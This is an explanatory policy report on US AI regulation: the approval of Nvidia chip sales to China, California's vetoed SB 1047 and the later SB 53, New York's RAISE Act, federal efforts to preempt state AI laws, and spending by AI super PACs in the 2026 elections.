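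By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China.

In November 2026, The New York Times reported that some of the approved buyers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Huang was also under scrutiny over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer in Singapore. US officials reportedly suspected the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members directly.

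According to the Times, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

Access to the president did not stop the Commerce Department and Congress from pursuing tighter controls on chips. Commerce moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Republicans and Democrats in Congress tried to add export controls to the annual defence bill, and the House leaders of both parties supported this. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. At the start of December these were still proposals, and Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists before the new Congress.

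This fits Culpepper's theory that business loses power when an issue attracts public attention. But the attention in this case came from a suspected spy and a change of party control in Congress, and debates over most AI rules will involve neither.

### Why cause is hard to show

Even in Nvidia's case, nobody can be certain that lobbying changed the December 2025 decision. Trump may have wanted the sales for his own reasons, such as better trade relations with China. Companies also tend to seek out officials who are likely to agree with them, so officials who side with a company might have done so without being lobbied.

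Comparing many decisions brings a different problem, because companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that AI companies are spending so much because Americans are demanding regulation. Suppose companies ignore bills with a 10 percent chance of passing and fight bills with a 60 percent chance, and their lobbying cuts that 60 to 30. Lobbying would have halved the chances of the bills they fought, but a researcher would find that those bills still passed three times as often as the ones they ignored.

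A better test would use events that change a company's access for reasons unrelated to policy, such as the sudden death or illness of an official it was close to. Researchers would need many such events, and there are still few binding AI rules in which to look for an effect. For a single decision, the best evidence is usually records of what a company asked for, who received the request and how the text changed afterwards.

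## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed, and what passed afterwards?

Anyone can compare the amendments one AI company requested to SB 1047 with the text lawmakers then adopted, but no comparable record exists for the governor's veto. The bill is therefore good evidence that a company can get a rule weakened, but not as good evidence that companies can get one stopped.

### What the bill required

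State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered versions that another company had fine-tuned, or trained further, using more than $10 million and at least 3×10²⁵ operations. Carnegie Endowment's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) describes the targets as systems just beyond the flagship models of the time, such as GPT-4. The bill applied to any company that did business in California, so relocating to another state would not have exempted a developer that still did business there.

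Before training a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol that specified the tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or a model's largely unsupervised criminal conduct; or other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

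Developers would also have had to publish a redacted protocol, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Employees could have taken their concerns to the state without retaliation.

The fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, although the attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order.

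The bill thus would have imposed disclosure, audit and liability rules on developers without requiring them to get a licence. Its ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model went somewhat further, but the developer would have been the first to judge whether a model was that dangerous.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

According to CoinGeek, an earlier version of SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer over negligent safety practices even if no catastrophe had followed. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The company wanted the law to deter companies from causing harm rather than enforce safety practices before any harm occurred.

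Wiener made large changes to the bill on 15 August. He narrowed the state's power to sue before a catastrophe, dropped a proposed regulatory body, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he also removed a perjury penalty, and that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Wiener said he had not accepted everything Anthropic requested but believed he had dealt with its core concerns. On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

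The text moved toward Anthropic's request within a month, which is strong evidence of influence, but Anthropic was not the only one asking for changes. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin credits conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, which had reasons to present the changes as a friendly compromise. Brookings (2024) also raises the possibility that misrepresentations of the bill's text influenced its final amendment.

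The changes amount to capture only if they hurt the public. Enforcement before a disaster matters a great deal if the disaster is a biological attack, since no fine can undo it. But in 2024 there was little agreed science that officials could use to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, and a company might have been sued over a reasonable disagreement.

### Who fought over it

The amendments won cautious support from Anthropic but from hardly anyone else in the industry. OpenAI announced its opposition after Wiener had amended the bill. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, calling the requirements premature and a duplication of federal work. Eight organisations, including NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, also signed a letter urging a veto, described in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*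 (2024). Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed or criticised the bill, as did former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress.

The bill's supporters had less money than its opponents, but more than 100 organisations and companies endorsed it, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

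Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Markup (2024) that he witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. The model was probably too small for the bill's main duties, but its whistleblower protections also covered smaller models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

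The bill's opponents lost every vote in the legislature. The history on LegiPlex shows the bill passing three Senate committees with no votes against it, then the full Senate by 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly approved it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

Opposition grew as the bill became weaker. But the number of supporters in the Senate fell by only two between May and August, and most of the increase in "no" votes matched a drop in the number of senators not voting, so the campaign against the bill seems to have persuaded few supporters to switch sides.

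Overriding the veto of SB 1047 would have taken 27 votes in the Senate, which the bill had received, and 54 in the Assembly, where it had passed with 48. According to the roll call on FastDemocracy, 15 Assembly members did not vote. The legislature did not override the veto by its 30 November deadline.

### How many people supported it?

Supporters could cite two polls showing that nearly 80 percent of voters supported the bill. Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned one of 1,136 voters across the United States and reported the results in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The Center for AI Safety, which also backed the bill, paid for the other, which found 77 percent support among Californians.

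Both described a bill that would make companies test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could, for example, help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Neither included an argument against the bill, and few people would probably object to it as described.

Opponents of the bill cited a poll with a very different result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. Respondents had just been told that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might take jobs out of California. They were given no argument in favour of the bill. The memo does not name a client, but The American Prospect reported that the California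 Chamber of Commerce was promoting the result just before the final votes.

The most useful poll was written jointly by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, and Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. The questions mentioned the audits, the new state board and the lawsuits, and gave arguments from both sides. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against among 1,018 likely California voters in September 2024. AIPI's own earlier results were similar, with 59 percent support in July (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024) and 65 percent in August.

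So perhaps three in five Californians supported the bill once someone had explained it to them. It is unclear how many would have known about it otherwise, and AIPI itself acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues. Vetoing the bill went against majority opinion but was unlikely to lose the governor many votes, and Culpepper predicts that business will do well in that situation.

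### The veto and the objections to the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. However, he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

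His point about size has some merit. Engineers keep getting more capability from less computing power, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. The bill would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed. His point about use is weaker against this bill. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous wherever its owner deploys it. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms his bill addressed.

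Critics in the industry worried more about open models, which anyone can download and alter. The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta founded, argued that the bill would unduly burden open-source development and leave start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems.

In response to fears of a compulsory "kill switch", an Assembly committee's analysis stated that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer itself controlled. This answers that fear but only part of the wider complaint, because a developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent others from using its model to cause catastrophic harm, which is harder once it has given the model away.

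The claim that the bill would crush small companies was mostly wrong, because few of them spend $100 million on one training run. A well-funded start-up could still have crossed the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Many more small companies would have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped releasing open models.

### Five explanations for the veto

Lobbying is the obvious explanation for the veto. Many business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, but he heard from supporters too, and the requests alone don't show that lobbying influenced him. His veto message doesn't mention open models or start-ups, the industry's most heavily pressed concerns. However, he had raised the bill's possible effect on open-source developers at a Salesforce conference earlier that month.

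Newsom may also have reached his view without much lobbying. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If he feared that the state would lose that position, the companies' structural power could have led to the veto even without any lobbying. But he did not oppose all AI regulation, since he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

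Newsom may also have vetoed the bill because he wanted to be president. Commentators already expected him to run, and a reputation for driving away the country's most valuable industry could have hurt his candidacy. But the national poll suggests that signing the bill would have been popular, so ambition explains the veto only if he cared more about donors and party leaders than about voters' opinions of SB 1047.

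Some of those party leaders were in Congress. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that the amendments had improved the bill but that it still had substantial problems. Their opposition, and Pelosi's, made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed. An essay by the bill's supporters on the blog Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that Pelosi wanted to deny Wiener a victory, and suggests that Andreessen Horowitz, whose campaign got most of the attention online, may not have had the most political clout.

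Finally, the bill had real flaws. "Reasonable care" would have meant little until a court interpreted it, and some of the drafting was odd. For instance, the definition of a modified model included copies fine-tuned below the computing threshold, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out cheaper fine-tuning, which is what most people who download a model can afford.

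These explanations overlap. A member of Congress might pass on a company's argument, and the argument might be correct. Newsom's calendar, his staff's advice on the bill and his office's messages from that summer would help separate them. If his staff recommended a veto before the campaign against the bill began, lobbying is a less likely cause. If he changed his mind after a particular call, it matters who called. If he vetoed the bill because of flaws in its text, one would expect his office to have told Wiener which changes would get him to sign it. California's public records law exempts correspondence with the governor's office, so outsiders may not see most of these records for a long time.

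What Newsom did with the next bill is easier to observe.

### California tries again

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. In its final report, in June 2025, the group favoured public disclosure by developers, outside risk assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It did not propose reviving SB 1047's liability provisions.

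Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on this work. In response to the experts' report, an Assembly committee amended the bill to require developers to disclose the capability levels at which they would take extra precautions. The amendments also required developers to say whether they could shut down a model in an emergency but, according to the California State Assembly analysis, did not require them to have that ability.

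Lawmakers then cut the bill further. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, and would not have to publish them. Anthropic supported the bill, but at least one Silicon Valley business group still opposed it.

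Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law casts doubt on his stated reason for the veto, that SB 1047 was too narrow. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also applies regardless of whether a model is deployed in a high-risk setting. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so in that respect it is narrower than SB 1047. The two bills differ much more in how much they require of companies.

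That could be explained by lobbying, by Newsom's own worries about innovation, or by his wanting experts to back him before he signed anything. It does not fit the idea that the size threshold was decisive. He signed despite the industry's remaining opposition, so business groups could not count on him to veto whatever they disliked.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version it passed was closer to SB 1047 and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An AI super PAC later campaigned against one of the bill's authors, Assemblymember Alex Bores.

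Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended version has no ban on release, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A governor can therefore use the threat of a veto to change a bill while still publicly signing it.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
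| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety duties before training | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
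| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Audits have since returned to state legislation. Illinois's July 2026 law, SB 315, requires annual audits starting in 2028. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent auditing in California.

### Dilution, learning or delay?

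In most respects, SB 53 looks like a diluted version of SB 1047. The provisions it dropped could have blocked a model's release or cost a developer a lot of money. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53 kept nearly all the disclosure requirements, which cost developers the least to meet.

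But SB 53 may also improve on SB 1047 in some ways. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish or follow its safety plan, without having to show that anyone was harmed or in imminent danger. A modest fine that officials can impose at that stage may change behaviour more than a huge one that requires harm or imminent danger. The revenue test also addressed the complaint about start-ups. Lawmakers seem to have learned from the first attempt, and some of these features might have been missing if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

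The delay was shorter than it appears for some duties and longer for others. SB 1047's safety duties would have started a year before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but its large fines would have applied only to violations from that date. Annual audits will start two years later than they would have under SB 1047, and in Illinois instead of California. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act bans releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, even though the California and New York legislatures had both voted for such a ban.

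## How far has the drive to override US state AI laws got?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, although technology companies and their allies in Washington had sought one for a year and a half. The campaign has still had some effect. An AI safety bill in Utah failed after the White House objected, and Colorado replaced its main AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court.

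### Why companies want one rule

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. A company that sells nationwide must track all these laws, and some rules are hard to reconcile. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Schruers also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

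There is a better argument for overriding state laws on frontier models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule on training applies in practice to the whole country, and voters in the other 49 states have no say in it. But conflicting requirements are less of a problem for frontier models, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois resemble one another and a company that complies with one has done much of the work for the others. Much of the patchwork that companies complain about concerns the use of AI, such as in hiring or deepfakes.

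Preemption is also an ordinary legal tool. In January 2026 a group of organisations made this point to Congress in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). They asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting national framework.

Critics object to overriding state laws before setting a national standard. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), writes that the 2025 proposals would have blocked state rules without any agreement on what should replace them. He contrasts them with earlier talks on a federal privacy law, which would have set a national standard and left states their authority over everything else. If Congress overrides state laws first, companies have fewer rules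 to follow and less reason to support a national standard later. Since most proposals for change fail, a temporary gap could last a long time.

### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, while Congress was considering preemption, CCIA published an estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

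About $39 billion of this would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and that preemption would raise AI adoption at professional services firms by 20 percent. He multiplies these to get a 3 percent gain, which he applies to the $1.3 trillion the government would spend on such firms over ten years.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. That is about $659 billion in 2035, of which the government would collect 17.3 percent, or $114 billion. The rest of the $561 billion comes from smaller amounts in earlier years.

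But the 1.5 percent in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it, not the effect of preempting state laws. Wagener credits the entire gain to preemption, which would be right only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy. Arnon also gives a "very preliminary" estimate that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, and CCIA's figure for preemption alone is 50 percent larger than that.

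If preemption instead made adoption 20 percent higher across the economy, as Wagener assumes for contractors, and the gain grew in proportion, preemption would account for one-sixth of the gain, or about $94 billion in tax revenue. This estimate still depends on the 20 percent figure, which is assumed rather than measured.

Six months earlier, during the first attempt at preemption, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) estimated the savings at up to $269 billion. It assumed the same 20 percent increase in adoption. The later total is more than double because Wagener switched to a different projection of how much AI as a whole would add to the economy. State laws may well slow adoption, but neither estimate measures by how much.

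### The moratorium and the defence bill

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing them into the 2025 budget reconciliation bill, which was exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what such a bill may contain, raised concerns, and Senator Ted Cruz then tied the ban more closely to federal broadband money. The bill added $500 million to the broadband programme, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the revised text probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at risk.

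The ban's breadth gave many people a reason to oppose it. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website lists self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and chatbots among the systems the ban would have covered. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen said that Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, doctors, parents' groups and child safety groups had allied against it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the ban.

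Preemption was more popular in the Senate than the lopsided vote makes it look. The following March, Blackburn herself proposed a bill to override state AI laws.

In November 2025, President Trump asked Republicans to put preemption into the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering the defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt also failed.

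Both attempts relied on a larger bill to carry a provision that might not have passed alone. They fit the prediction that companies will find it easier to stop laws than to pass them, since this time the companies' side needed a majority at every stage. Preemption also threatens the power of state officials, who already have staff, legal expertise and a reason to act together. Thirty-six state attorneys general signed a joint statement against broad preemption, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026). Most proposals to restrain AI companies don't have the support of such a well-organised group.

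### Acting without Congress

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to federal broadband money not needed for building networks. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

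The order did not cancel any state law. To block one, the task force has to persuade a judge, and a state can keep its law if it is willing to lose federal funds. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (June 2026) reported no sign that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld funds. This is hard to reconcile with Clubic's report the same month that the task force had joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

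On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to spare zoning rules, rules on a state's own use of AI, and general laws that protect children and consumers. This proposed override was narrower than the moratorium. However, the White House opposed a new federal AI regulator and relied on existing agencies and industry-led standards, so Butler's objection still applied.

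Blackburn's bill, which she released the same week, offered more in return for preemption. MeriTalk's *Blackburn Rolls Out 300-Page AI Plan to Create 1 Federal Rulebook* describes its child safety duties for online platforms, new rights for copyright holders and annual outside audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias. By June, Congress had stalled on both proposals.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be invalid wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). At the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

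### From a ceiling to a floor

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 offered a more serious exchange, with federal audits and fines in return for the three-year limit on state laws. Two technology trade groups supported it, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it could not even serve as a basis for discussion. The AFL-CIO, the main US labour federation, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed it.

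Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States could no longer set stricter rules than Congress, even if new dangers appeared. The draft's preemption also extended beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

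Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. They introduced the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its preemption clause covers only developers' duties to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits and report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. States would keep authority over child safety, the use of AI and their own purchases of it. According to Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, backed the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more cautious.

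In exchange, the bill would restrain developers more than the state laws it targets do. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need an annual outside audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to give licensed assessors continuing access to their records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

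The FRONTIER Act would not amount to deregulation, but it would make some restraint depend on fewer people. State attorneys general could help enforce the audit and disclosure duties, but only the Secretary could issue an emergency order. A company that had won over the Secretary would therefore have little reason to fear one.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

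Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which changed what Trahan had to concede. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the bill would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

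| Proposal | State laws it would override | What federal law would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium (2025) | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | No safety duties |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on how companies build models, for three years | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
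| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Only laws that protect people less than the bill does | Similar duties, plus rules for AI that helps build AI |

A federal floor can still leave companies with different rules in different states. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, it would override a state's 30-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. It would be harder to decide whether a state law was more protective if it set a shorter deadline but defined incidents more narrowly, as some might. Trahan has not released the full text, so it's unclear whether courts would compare whole laws or single provisions.

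The switch to a floor also gives companies less reason to accept federal rules, which other industries have accepted to escape state ones. It makes the bill more attractive to Democrats but harder to get past a Republican president who asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard. The July version offered companies more. Even so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising it.

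Schruers and Butler discussed the bill's prospects on 1 December with Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. If they are right, state laws will remain the main binding limits on frontier developers in the United States through most of 2027.

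### Did the threat deter states anyway?

A state legislator might drop a bill because the federal government could sue over it, withhold money from the state or override it. So a preemption campaign could reduce the number of new state rules even if it fails.

The clearest case is Fiefia's own bill, HB 286. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

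The timing suggests that the letter mattered, although the bill might have failed without it. Republican state senators have political reasons to listen to a Republican president, whether or not he can legally override their laws. The case is evidence of the White House's influence, but whether AI companies influenced its decision to write the letter is a separate question.

Colorado's case is harder to interpret. Its 2024 AI Act, which regulated high-risk AI systems, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. No court had yet ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

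Colorado lawmakers may have feared losing in court or losing broadband money. But they had reason to settle the law's contents that spring anyway, because it was due to take effect in June, and governors elsewhere had blocked broad AI bills they thought too burdensome for the industry. Separating these explanations would require knowing which provisions lawmakers planned to drop before the suits began. The case also provides little evidence about frontier safety, since the act covered high-risk uses of AI, not how developers train the most capable models.

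Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5, which covers AI in employment, consumer services and platforms for young people, with support from both parties. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed it even though CCIA had opposed it at a hearing in March and asked him on 7 May to veto it, warning of a fragmented regulatory environment. Illinois adopted its frontier law in July, after the executive order and the June draft, and California adopted its framework for independent auditing in September.

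State legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper also found that the new bills tended to be narrower and that some Republican leaders had cited Trump's order when they blocked bills. The order may still have deterred some bills, because nobody knows how many legislators would have introduced without it. They may also have narrowed their bills because of lessons from earlier vetoes.

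The deterrent effect seems to have been strongest in Republican-led states. This matters less for frontier safety because developers that do business in California already have to follow its law. The deterrent effect may do more harm later, because a federal minimum standard would need Republican votes in the Senate, and senators from states with their own frontier laws might be more willing to provide them.

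After defying the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

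## What did AI super PACs achieve in the 2026 elections?

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 elections, one to keep AI regulation light and the other to strengthen it. Most of the candidates they backed won, but many of those candidates would have won anyway. The light-regulation network set out to punish one politician, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores. He lost a close primary, and people still disagree about whether the attacks hurt or helped him.

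### A strategy from the crypto industry

Leading the Future, the network that favors light regulation, took its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies and possible allies in both parties. The fund can influence politicians even while most of it is unspent, because any of them could be the next target. Supporting both parties gives the industry allies in power whoever wins.

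Fairshake spent nearly $200 million around the 2024 elections, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική*. Some of it went to defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of cryptocurrency, and Washington became much friendlier to the industry afterwards. But Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won easily, so he might have lost anyway. He won a Senate seat again in 2026. That March, Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, which she won.

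This strategy was bound to be harder to use for AI. As Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Fairshake was fighting for a product that only a small minority of Americans own. Few voters had a reason to object to a crypto-friendly candidate. Many more had views about AI, because they feared for their jobs or thought that data centres would raise their electricity bills.

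### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants one national set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to the filings tallied in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Leading the Future funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. One of its two strategists, Josh Vlasto, used to be Fairshake's spokesperson.

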